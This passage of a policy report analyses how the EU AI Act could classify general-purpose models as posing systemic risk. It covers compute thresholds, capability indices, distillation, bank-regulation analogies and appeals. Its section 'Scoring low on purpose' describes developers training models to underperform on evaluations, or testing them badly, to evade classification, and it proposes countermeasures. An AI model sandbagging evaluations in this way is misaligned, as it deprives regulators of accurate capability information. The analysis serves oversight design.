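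Published facts settle only 18 of the table's 54 entries, all through the index score. The "either" and "both" rules can sometimes classify a model without a compute figure, since a model that scores at least 57 on the index is always in the class under "either", and one that scores lower is always outside it under "both". The weighted score always requires a compute figure, though sometimes a very rough one is enough. For example, Mistral Large 4 would need 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP to enter the class, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, the largest run on its 2025 list.

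### What each model's class depends on

Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are probably in the class under all five rules that don't use reach. No model is certain to be outside the class under all five, because an undisclosed training run above 10^25 FLOP would put even the weakest model in it under the compute-alone and "either" rules. Mistral Large 4, like Llama 3.1 405B, could have a lot of compute and a middling score.

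GPT-6.2 Sol's classification is the easiest to change. Its score equals the reference model's, so losing one point would exclude it under capability alone. Scores do shift by that much. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October and 59 in November, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had slightly revised the index. Sol's classification also depends on its compute. OpenAI charges a quarter of Astra's price for Sol, which suggests a smaller model but does not establish its size. If OpenAI used less than 10^25 FLOP, Sol is included under capability alone and "either" but excluded under the other three rules.

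Gemini 4 Argon's class depends mainly on the choice of reference model. A cut-off of 50 instead of 57 would include it under the capability-only rule. Google could also settle its class under the "either" rule by publishing a compute figure.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's class depends on its token count under the compute-alone and "either" rules, and on the breakdown of the index under the capability rule. Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, the German edition of the firm's site, lists separate scores for six fields. In strategy and operations, Kimi scores 58 points, the same as the reference model, GPT-6 Astra, after rounding. In engineering, it scores 51 against Astra's 62. Kimi would therefore just about match Astra in one field, although it is 11 points behind overall.

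For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, compute determines the class under three of the five rules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need at least 14 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 to reach the weighted cut-off. A 14-fold increase is in line with the growth of frontier training runs over two years.

A test of a specific hazard would affect Kimi's classification more than a compute figure would. The index has no dedicated tests of hacking or biological weapons, but K3.1 Pro solves 81% of the hacking tasks in Moonshot's own test. If the rule also admitted any model scoring above 80% on that test, Kimi would be in the class. If a regulator accepted developers' danger levels as a condition, OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in cybersecurity would qualify that model too. However, these levels are a poor basis for comparing models because each company defines its own.

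Nobody outside the companies can apply the reach rule to individual models. Röttger and colleagues note that very little information on users per model is public, and even less is specific to the EU. They suggest starting the reporting several months before fixing the thresholds. The presumption at 10,000 business users may be easier to apply than a count of actual users, because Annex XIII refers to business users to whom the provider has made the model available. A provider with 10,000 EU business customers could meet the condition on the first day it offers a new model to all of them.

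Counting users by product name could also give the wrong total. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with additional safety measures for public use. The users of both would count towards one total.

### The same models on another index

A cut-off of 57 is meaningless unless the version of the index is specified. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 61 on the previous version, at the model's second-highest effort setting. On the current version, it scores 37 at the highest setting. With a fixed cut-off of 57, Muse Spark would have left the class because the tests became harder. Comparing scores over time can also hide progress. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June and Fable 5.2 scores 65 now, although the tests became harder in between.

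A rule based on distance from the leading model can still change a model's class when the tests change. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. A rule covering all models within 10 points of the leader would have included the best open-weight model under the old version but not the new one. A regulator who changes indices should therefore score the reference model on the new version as well.

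Five percent of the index rewards models for not guessing when they lack an answer. This is reasonable in a guide for customers, but a risk classification based on the index would rate a more honest model as slightly more dangerous.

The top of the list is fairly stable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names the same two models as the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it is weak at software engineering. The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, so it is closer to a risk regulator's concerns. The order of the two leaders matters only if one of them is the reference model.

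An absolute standard can change the classification completely. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If a regulator set the cut-off there, none of the six would be in the class, even though one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the UK's hardest test network in every run.

### Skill that comes from other models

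Compute and capability diverge partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another, usually stronger one. The new model gains skill that was developed with the compute used to train the other. DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 much of its reasoning ability this way, using a model from its R1 series as the teacher. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, all post-training together took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than 0.2%, which is too small a share to notice in the total.

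Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter version needed about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the large model's compute. Suppose the large model wrote 100 billion tokens of training text for it. At two operations per parameter and token, that would take

2 × 405 × 10^9 × 10^11 = 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The AI Act counts this computation, but it adds only 11% to the small model's total.

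Counting the teacher's own training as well would go too far. The 8B model would then count as having 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and fall into the class, although it ranks 29th of 33 in the JRC table, because distillation does not pass on all of the teacher's capabilities. Asking each provider which models supplied training data would be more useful. If one of them is a systemic-risk model, the regulator could test the new model whatever its compute. This would work less well if a company had trained on a competitor's output without permission, since it would be unlikely to say so.

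Other kinds of data can also raise small models' scores. In one of Meta's experiments, a small amount of extra training on practice questions raised Llama 3 8B's score on a school mathematics test by 24%. The same training barely changed the 405B model's score. Part of such a gain may come from familiarity with the type of question, so a small model with a surprisingly high score should take a second test that its developer has not prepared it for.

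How much of a given mismatch comes from distillation is hard to tell. Raschka cautions that a difference in scores doesn't reveal its cause, since training data, post-training, tools and settings all affect the result. DeepSeek-V3 also had a more efficient design than Llama 3.1 405B and came out five months later. The cause matters little for classification, because a model that can do something dangerous can do it however it learned to.

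### Compute spent in use

Developers can also improve results by letting a model work longer on each problem. The extra computation happens each time someone uses the model, and none of it counts towards the 10^25 threshold. Fable 5.2 averages 44 minutes and $26.54 per task in the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis. It generated 275 million tokens over the whole test, almost four times the median for comparable models.

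The same model can therefore be in or out of a class depending on its settings. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points at its second-highest effort setting, which cost 63 cents per task, and 61 at the highest, which cost 95 cents. With a cut-off of 60, switching to the highest setting would have put the model in the class without any change to its training.

Adding this computation to training compute would not help. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters handles as many tokens as Fable did in the index, 275 million written and 28.3 billion read. Even if it processes every one of them from scratch, this takes

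2 × 10^11 × 2.86 × 10^10 = 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP

which is less than a thousandth of the legal threshold. The effect on capability is large compared with the amount of compute, so the total says little about it.

Training compute is also harder to estimate for models that do more computation when they are used. Epoch AI does not infer training compute from test results for reasoning models such as o1, because part of their performance comes from computation after training. This method filled many gaps in the compute estimates for 2024 models, but it is therefore of little use for most current ones.

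Larger training runs have also become a less reliable sign of a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Each earlier GPT generation had been about a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its initial training to continue that trend, but OpenAI did not follow it.

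A regulator can deal with this by fixing the conditions of the test. It should run each model at the highest setting users can buy and publish the cost per task with the score. For open-weight models, users can set the limit themselves, so the tester has to choose a budget that a serious attacker could afford. If a provider later adds a higher setting, the regulator should repeat the test, even though the provider has not trained a new model.

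## Gaming, revision and appeal: what bank regulation shows

A provider that knows the rule can train, test and release its models with the cut-off in mind, and can dispute the result afterwards. AI regulators have hardly any experience with this. Bank supervisors have more, because they use a composite indicator to decide which banks must hold extra capital.

### How supervisors designate systemic banks

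Each year the Basel Committee, which sets common standards for bank supervisors, scores the world's largest banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, publishes the resulting list every November. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do worldwide, not how likely the failure is. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out 13 indicators in five categories, each with a weight of 20%:

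- size, measured by total exposures;
- cross-border claims and liabilities;
- interconnectedness, meaning claims on and debts to other financial firms, plus the bank's own securities;
- substitutability, or how hard it would be to replace services such as payments and custody (holding securities for clients);
- complexity, measured by privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets and securities held for trading or sale.

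On each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for all banks in the sample, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. Growth across the whole industry therefore doesn't push more banks above the cutoff, whereas it does push more AI models above a fixed compute threshold. But a bank's score can rise just because other banks have shrunk.

A bank that reaches 130 points goes on the list, and its score determines how much extra capital it must hold. The thresholds and surcharges in this table come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, and the numbers of banks come from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest list.

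| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The Committee caps the substitutability category at 500 points. In 2013 it found that the category affected banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended. For a bank with 1,000 points in the category, the cap reduces the contribution to its total score from 200 points to 100, a difference of one bucket. The cap has spared JP Morgan a higher surcharge for ten years in a row, according to *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*.

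Supervisors can depart from the score only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement than to raise it, while foreign supervisors need a stronger case to raise it.

### One bank's score

Anyone can check a score, because the banks publish their indicators and the Committee publishes the totals. BNP Paribas' *Disclosure for G-SIIs indicators as of 31 December 2024* (2025) reports total exposures of €2,754 billion, and the total for the sample was €112,282 billion. The bank's score for size is therefore

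2,754 / 112,282 × 10,000 = 245

The same calculation for the other indicators gives these scores:

| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | total exposures 245 | 245 |
| Cross-border activity | claims 548, liabilities 580 | 564 |
| Interconnectedness | claims on financial firms 381, debts to them 254, own securities 206 | 280 |
| Substitutability | custody 306, payments 163, underwriting 318, trading 127 | 231 |
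| Complexity | derivatives 469, hard-to-value assets 447, securities 279 | 398 |
| Average of the categories | | 344 |

(Underwriting and trading count half as much as custody and payments.)

A score of 344 belongs in bucket 3, but BNP Paribas was in bucket 2 on the 2025 list, which used these data. Extra figures at the end of the bank's disclosure probably explain the difference. They treat the countries of the EU's banking union as a single jurisdiction, which lowers the cross-border score to 276 and the total to 286, within bucket 2. The Committee acknowledges that supervisory judgement can put a bank in a bucket that doesn't match its score, so an outsider can reproduce the score exactly and still get the bucket wrong. In 2026 the bank moved up to bucket 3.

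### Shrinking at the end of the year

The indicators that measure a bank's positions record them as they stand on the last day of the financial year. If BNP Paribas had cut its derivatives by a tenth on that day, its score would have dropped by about 3 points. That would hardly matter to BNP Paribas, which scored 344, but it could lower the capital requirement of a bank scoring 331 by half a percentage point for a whole year. Bankers call such temporary reductions window-dressing.

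Banks also do less business at the end of December for other reasons, so a year-end drop alone is weak evidence of gaming. *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) separates the causes using quarterly data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. It compares banks near a bucket threshold with banks further away, before and after the capital rules took effect in 2016. In a hypothetical case, banks near a threshold cut derivatives by 4% at year-end before the rules and by 12% after, while the other banks cut them by 4% and then 7%. The 3-point rise among the other banks would reflect changes that affected all banks, and the remaining 5 points of the 8-point rise near the threshold would be the effect of the rules.

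In the real data, the two groups behaved similarly before the rules, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut much more. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end drop in derivatives to the rules, roughly €30 trillion in contract value or 5% of the world total, although derivatives make up only 6.67% of the score. A later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, puts the effect at 3% to 5%. The evidence was weaker for repos, a form of short-term secured lending.

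Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik compared European banks' year-end scores with estimates from neighbouring quarters to assess the consequences for the list. According to the summary by Naylor and colleagues, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 than they would have had otherwise, and three avoided designation.

Three banking trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Committee that the evidence was not robust. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large US banks, argues that scores also fall at year-end for banks that are not on the list and so have no reason to manipulate them. This is a fair objection to a simple comparison of listed and unlisted banks, but a weaker one to a comparison of banks by their distance from a threshold. An unlisted bank with 125 points does have a reason to stay below 130, the score at which it would be listed. A bigger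 weakness is that Naylor and colleagues used confidential data, so few outsiders can check their results.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee called window-dressing "unacceptable" and proposed to average most indicators over the year. It considered daily, month-end and quarter-end values, and saw benefits in daily ones. Suppose a bank holds derivatives worth 100 all year but only 70 during the last five days:

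| Reporting method | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Year-end | 70 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 92.5 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 97.5 |
| Daily average | 99.6 |

Some evidence suggests that averaging works. Naylor and colleagues cite a study of a different capital rule, which some countries apply to quarter-end positions and others to daily averages. European banks, which could use quarter-end figures, withdrew from repo markets at the end of a quarter much more than banks that had to average. The consultation closed in June 2024, but the systemic bank rules in force in August 2026 still used year-end figures.

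### Training just under the line, or in parts

Averaging over time would not help an AI regulator, because a model's training compute doesn't go back up after the reporting date, as a bank's positions do after year-end. A provider can plan to stay under the threshold. If it stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the 1.05 × 10^25 it had planned, it uses 6% less compute and scores 0.006 lower on the logarithmic scale for Models A and B, but the presumption of systemic risk no longer applies.

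The incentive to stay below a threshold may be stronger than in banking, where most thresholds change the requirement by half a percentage point. In the EU, the provider of a model that crosses the threshold takes on all the additional duties at once. This is another reason to have two or three levels of duty.

There seems to be no published evidence that developers stop training just below 10^25 FLOP. Naylor and colleagues' method could also test this by comparing the number of models just under the threshold before and after the AI Act. But outside estimates of compute can be wrong by a factor of two, so only the AI Office, with the providers' own logs, could make this comparison reliably.

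A bank cannot lower its score by moving business to a subsidiary, because the Basel Committee scores each banking group as a whole. The AI Act classifies individual models, which makes splitting harder to prevent. A provider could train four specialised models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each and sell them as one service that forwards each question to the right model. Training would take 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but no single model would exceed the threshold of 10^25. Similarly, a model with 24,000 business users exceeds the threshold of 10,000, but three versions with 8,000 users each do not.

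The closest equivalent to a group-wide score would be to test the service as customers use it and to add up the users of closely related versions. Adding up compute is harder to justify, because four separate models are not necessarily as capable as one model trained with their combined compute.

### When a modified model counts as new

A provider could also have a modest model assessed and then improve it through a series of updates. The regulator needs to know when the result is a different model. Another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed.

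Their preferred measure uses the four abilities from the companion study on general-purpose models, such as comprehension and reasoning. It adds up the changes in level:

distance = |change in ability 1| + … + |change in ability 4|

Measuring distance by the largest change in any one ability, instead of the sum of the changes, would make the rule easier to evade. Suppose four updates each raise a different ability by 0.4 levels, and a model counts as new at a distance of 1. The largest change never exceeds 0.4, so the model never counts as new. The sum reaches 1.2 after the third update, so the model then counts as new. Using the sum works only if the regulator compares each version with the one it last assessed. If it compares each version with the one just before, every distance is 0.4 and the model never counts as new.

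The second measure compares the two versions' answers to individual questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they agree on 90%, the similarity is 0.25 / 0.35, or about 0.7, compared with 1 for identical answers.

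Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first measure because it captures broad changes, which suits the question of whether a general-purpose model has become a different one. They note that it would miss a model's improvement at only a few specific tasks. This is a drawback for systemic risk, since a sharp gain in hacking skill could be such an improvement. The second measure can detect that gain if the regulator uses questions from the relevant field. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold for both measures to policymakers.

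Measuring behaviour after every update is expensive, so the researchers also consider stand-ins such as the compute, data or cost of the modification. They warn that the relationship between these stand-ins and behaviour differs between techniques, and that adding a skill is much harder than removing one. They suggest running experiments first, such as compressing several models to different degrees and measuring how their abilities change.

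The Commission already uses compute as a proxy for how much an update changes a model, with a threshold of a third of the original training compute. That rule is simple, but Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered model's knowledge of viruses with less than half a percent of the original compute. A short test for each hazard therefore also seems necessary after any substantial update.

### Scoring low on purpose

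Banks report figures from accounts that auditors and supervisors examine, and a bank that wants a lower score has to give up some business, if only for a few days. An AI provider, by contrast, may run the tests itself, and it loses little if the model does badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways a provider can get a bad result, by training the model to do worse or by testing a capable model badly, for example with poor tools.

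With their formula, a provider would get the largest effect from GPQA-diamond, the science test, because one point there moves the score most. Qwen2.5-72B is 0.115 above the cut-off. A provider with a model at that level could get it out of the class by losing

0.115 / 3.27 = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, which is about seven of some 200 questions.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend several countermeasures:

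- The regulator prescribes the procedure. On the question-and-answer tests, models reason step by step without worked examples. Agents get a command line, Python and an editing tool.
- Providers may not train on the test questions, either to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose violations.
- The regulator can keep hidden test sets, which show whether a model does unusually well or badly on the public questions.
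- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the provider says it used, the regulator's result counts.

The last rule works well against careless or dishonest testing, but less well against a model trained to fail, because it would also fail when the regulator tests it. Hidden questions can catch such a model if the provider trained it to fail only on the public ones, but many are needed. With 200 public and 200 hidden questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting that gap with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 questions in each set.

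Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to deter providers, because customers take a low score as a sign of a weak model. That is plausible for mathematics and coding, but not for tests of virus design, where a low score is good publicity. For such tests, the regulator should copy the asymmetry in the bank rules by requiring more proof for a result that lowers the classification than for one that raises it. It could accept a provider's own high score but verify a low one.

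The European Commission has had detailed rules for doing this since the summer. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a decision requesting access for an evaluation can cover the model's weights, source code and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's access, which helps keep hidden questions from the provider. It can appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they had with providers in at least the previous 12 months.

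### A current method or a predictable one

Hobbhahn and colleagues want to revise the tests, the cut-offs and the instructions every six months. They would drop a test once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. Bank supervisors update the data every year but rarely change the method. The cut-off of 130 points dates from the end of 2012, and the cap on substitutability remains, although the Committee meant to look for a way to remove it.

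The AI Act's procedure is slower than the one the study recommends. The Commission can specify and update the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under the Act and that Parliament or the Council can block. Putting every test and weight into a delegated act would make six-monthly revisions impractical. Putting only the general method there and listing the tests in guidelines would be more workable, but guidelines are not binding, so a provider could challenge them more easily.

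Frequent revision makes planning harder, because a provider that starts a long training run in January may find in August that the tests and the cut-off have changed. But a method that stays the same for years is easier to game. The Basel Committee publishes cut-offs and totals so that banks can see how their actions affect their scores, and banks can also use these figures to work out how much they need to cut to fall below a cut-off.

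A regulator can reduce this conflict by changing some parts of the method more freely than others. Providers have no legitimate need to know the hidden test questions, so the regulator can replace them at any time with equally difficult ones. Weights, cut-offs and the kinds of tests should change only on dates announced in advance. A model whose provider has already notified the Commission could stay under the version of the method that applied at the time, unless a test reveals a serious new danger.

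### Contesting a classification

Under Article 52, a provider can contest the class by submitting a rebuttal with its notification, arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the capability condition. It can also request reassessment of a designation after six months. A provider whose model is in the class because of its compute, and whose rebuttal has failed, cannot request reassessment under the article, even if the model later falls far behind the frontier.

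A request for reassessment must give new reasons, so a provider could cite a later test or a large drop in users, but could not argue that the Commission had used the wrong weights from the start. It would have to take that complaint to court.

A decision that relies on a score needs published weights. Suppose the Commission designated Mistral Large with a formula that gave mathematics 29% of the weight. A provider that knew this could show that the model would be outside the class at 28%, and ask why 29% is right. It could not make that argument, or find a faulty entry such as the 73% for Llama 2 7B, if it knew only that the model scored above the cut-off. Publishing the weights is not enough, because the decision also needs to explain why the Commission chose them and why it followed the score in this case. BNP Paribas' bucket in 2025 illustrates the same problem, since the published formula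 did not account for it.

The 2026 procedural regulation provides such safeguards for fines, but not for designations. Before the Commission fines a provider, the provider receives preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, and can see the file. Outside lawyers and technical experts can also see most confidential documents, but internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel stay closed. The general right to be heard in EU law should also protect providers in a designation, but there are no set deadlines or rules on access to the calculations. The Commission could voluntarily follow the fines procedure for designations, and it would be sensible to include the full table of scores.

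By early December 2026, no publicly known decision on a rebuttal or reassessment had tested any of this. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" before using its formal powers. These may resolve disputes quickly, but unless the Office publishes its reasoning, the next provider will not know how it weighed the evidence.
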